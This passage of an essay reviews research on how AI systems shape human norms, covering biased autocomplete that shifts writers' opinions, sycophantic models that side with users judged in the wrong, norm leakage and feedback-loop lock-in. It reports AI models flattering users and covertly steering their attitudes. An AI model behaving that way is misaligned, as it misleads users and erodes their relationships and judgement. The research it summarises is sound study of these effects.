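An AI model's uniform answers have no effect if people ignore them, which is the case where s is zero in the toy model. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian and American participants wrote with AI autocomplete. The Indian participants accepted 25% of its suggestions and the Americans 19%, and the Indians' writing became more American in content and style. The experiment shows a change in what people express, but it doesn't show that anyone came to prefer American customs.

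Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and allowed 55 of them, chosen at random, to use AI. About half of those 55 had it generate much of the text. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. However, participants chose how much to use it, and people with no strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

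Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions as well as text. Their abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues. An AI assistant gave some of them autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side, and a survey afterwards showed that their attitudes had moved towards that side. The issues included the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* adds that participants did not notice the shift in their attitudes, and that explaining the AI's bias to them before or after the task did not reduce the shift.

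A machine's bias can influence people even when they don't always adopt its answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot showed participants sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy. Participants then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, but their judgements still became more biased overall.

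These experiments each involve one sitting, but norms would spread over many rounds of interaction. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses a mathematical model and simulations to study what happens when people and language models keep influencing each other. If people trust the language models too much, the group can settle confidently on a false belief, and its views become less varied well before then.

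In the toy model, if m is fixed at 0.7, p can never rise above 0.7. But if a company keeps retraining its companion on users' messages, and support for the norm is always ten points higher in the replies than among users, p keeps rising until almost everyone agrees. The paper's evidence for such a loop in real use comes from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. The range of concepts in these conversations narrowed when new model versions appeared, which the paper treats as partial support. The range could also have narrowed because people started using the new versions for different tasks.

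AI could also influence people who never use it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) points out that people match the tone of those they talk to, so someone who merely receives AI-written messages may start to write in a similar style.

### Sycophantic advice about conflicts

Many of the personal questions people bring to a companion are about quarrels, and sycophantic advice is close to what they would get from a companion that agrees with each user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in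 51% of these cases. In one post, described by The Decoder, a person had hung rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with an AI for eight turns. Those whose AI took their side rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale than those whose AI disapproved of their actions. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after critical advice.

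These results are hard to interpret because the flattering AI was compared with a critical one. The flattering version may have made people stubborn, or the critical version may have made them apologetic. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, made a neutral version by using a second AI step to remove approving language from the replies. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic AI did not lead them to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral AI. This does not contradict Cheng and colleagues' result, because blaming the other person is different from feeling in the right. But it suggests that Cheng and colleagues' critical AI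 caused part of the difference they found.

Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal dilemmas 12 times with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to use no AI in the study. The dilemmas involved actions that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. The sycophantic group became no more certain than the neutral group and no less intellectually humble, contrary to what we would expect if repeated agreement hardened people's views. A single conversation may have more effect on political views, since the paper cites work by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made them more extreme. The evidence that agreement hardens views is therefore mixed, and three weeks may be too short to settle the question.

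The sycophantic AI did affect how people felt about their relationships. Over the three weeks, its users rated their satisfaction with real social contact at an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to sycophantic AI expected that a friend, partner or relative would need slightly more effort to understand them. Both differences are small, about 0.2 standard deviations. They may be early signs that people expect more of a listener, but the researchers did not ask how friends ought to behave, so the results do not establish a change in norms.

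### Norm leakage

In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (2026), Gu, Chen and colleagues propose that habits people learn with AI carry over to how they talk to and judge other people. They call this norm leakage. A user who finds that blunt commands work as well as polite requests, and that the AI never takes offence, practises being blunt many times a day. Sycophantic AI strengthens the habit because it rarely objects. They compare norm leakage to the way people who recycle at work become more likely to recycle at home.

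*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) tested whether believing that a partner is an AI affects how people judge someone else afterwards. Participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner that was always GPT-4, though the researchers told half of them it was a person called Alex. They then rated a caption by someone called Taylor. Across two experiments with 1,261 people, those who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor's caption 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations lower than those who thought they had worked with a person. They had also been more demanding towards their partner, but no less polite.

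*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) examined cooperation instead. Its 4,171 participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. They played ten rounds with a program, which the researchers described as either a bot or a person, and ten more with a real person. In the second of two experiments, the odds of cooperating with the real person were 26% lower for participants who thought they had just played a bot. The drop was larger in the first experiment, but there, participants who thought they had played a bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner was one, which could explain some of the drop.

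People who had faced a program that always acted selfishly became less cooperative with their new partner after a few rounds, whether they had thought the program was a bot or a person.

Neither study had a group that skipped the first partner, so it is unclear whether people became harsher after a bot or kinder after what they took to be a person. If they became kinder, AI causes harm mainly when it replaces human contact. Both studies also measured the effects within minutes, and Tey and colleagues say that nobody knows how long the effect they found lasts. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence is short-term. They cite other experiments in which unfair treatment by an AI made people less willing to punish an unrelated wrongdoer, and in which machines that displayed emotions made real people seem less human.

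Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, are more sceptical. They discuss insults to voice assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and find little evidence that people who insult a machine go on to insult other people. In one study they cite, people who were abusive towards robots also posted more abuse in general, but the researchers put this down to antisocial tendencies. Lima and Morisseau compare the worry to the fear that video games make players violent, which later research has largely revised.

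Bluntness may also be the wrong habit to look for in companion users. Many of De Freitas and colleagues' participants were courteous to a companion they had just met, but a user who is kind to their companion could still come to expect a partner who is always awake, never busy and never in need of comfort. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, ask whether people will start to expect humans to act more like AI. They propose surveying how much care, exchange, hierarchy and sexual intimacy people expect from each kind of relationship with a human or an AI. To test norm leakage more directly than captions or games do, researchers could give companions to a random half of a group and repeat the questions about human friends over a year.

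### Objections

Distrust of AI did little to protect people from sycophantic advice in one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments. In it, 801 people imagined being in a conflict and read advice that supposedly came from either a person or an AI. The wording was identical, but people trusted the AI's advice less and rated its quality lower. Sycophantic advice still changed how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, with no significant difference between the two sources, though the experiment could have missed a small one. Users of biased autocomplete had even less protection, since they did not notice its influence.

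Competition may also dilute any one system's norms. In the toy model, m then becomes the average across systems, weighted by use. If two equally popular companions have m = 1 and m = 0.2, the average is 0.6 and p does not change. With m = 1 and m = 0.8, the average is 0.9 and p still rises to 0.72 after ten rounds. Competition therefore helps only if the systems lean in different directions. The 21 models in Zhang, Milli and colleagues' study mostly leaned in one direction, and the three companies' models edited essays similarly. Competition may work better on other norms, since Borah and colleagues found that Llama tended to favour personal preferences and Mistral social customs.

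Variety within each system may matter more than the number of systems. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected four answers to a request in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases. The figure rose to 60% when they asked a model for four replies that "represent diverse values". The models could express other norms but rarely did so by default. Schaeffer and colleagues also made models' answers more varied by changing only the prompt. A companion could use this method to offer several views of a quarrel, though a user in distress may not want four answers.

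The most hopeful objection is that companions could spread better norms. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports experiments in which people chose personality traits for men and women with an AI's help. AI suggestions that reinforced gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, and suggestions that challenged stereotypes reversed the pattern. Cheng and colleagues' critical AI may also have encouraged people to apologise.

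However, good effects may not last as long as bad ones. In Harrell and Traeger's second experiment, people who had played with a cooperative program were more cooperative with their next partner at first, but the benefit disappeared by the third to fifth round. The harm from a selfish program appeared by the fourth round and lasted until the end of the game. The programs were simple and the games were short, so the same may not be true of a companion that someone talks to for years.

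Lima and Morisseau warn that assistants that lecture people about sexism may provoke them into doing the opposite. Users may also choose a companion that asks less of them. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best rather than because its advice was more useful. A companion that sometimes told users to apologise would probably lose some to a more flattering rival, though almost half of the participants preferred the neutral or challenging AI.
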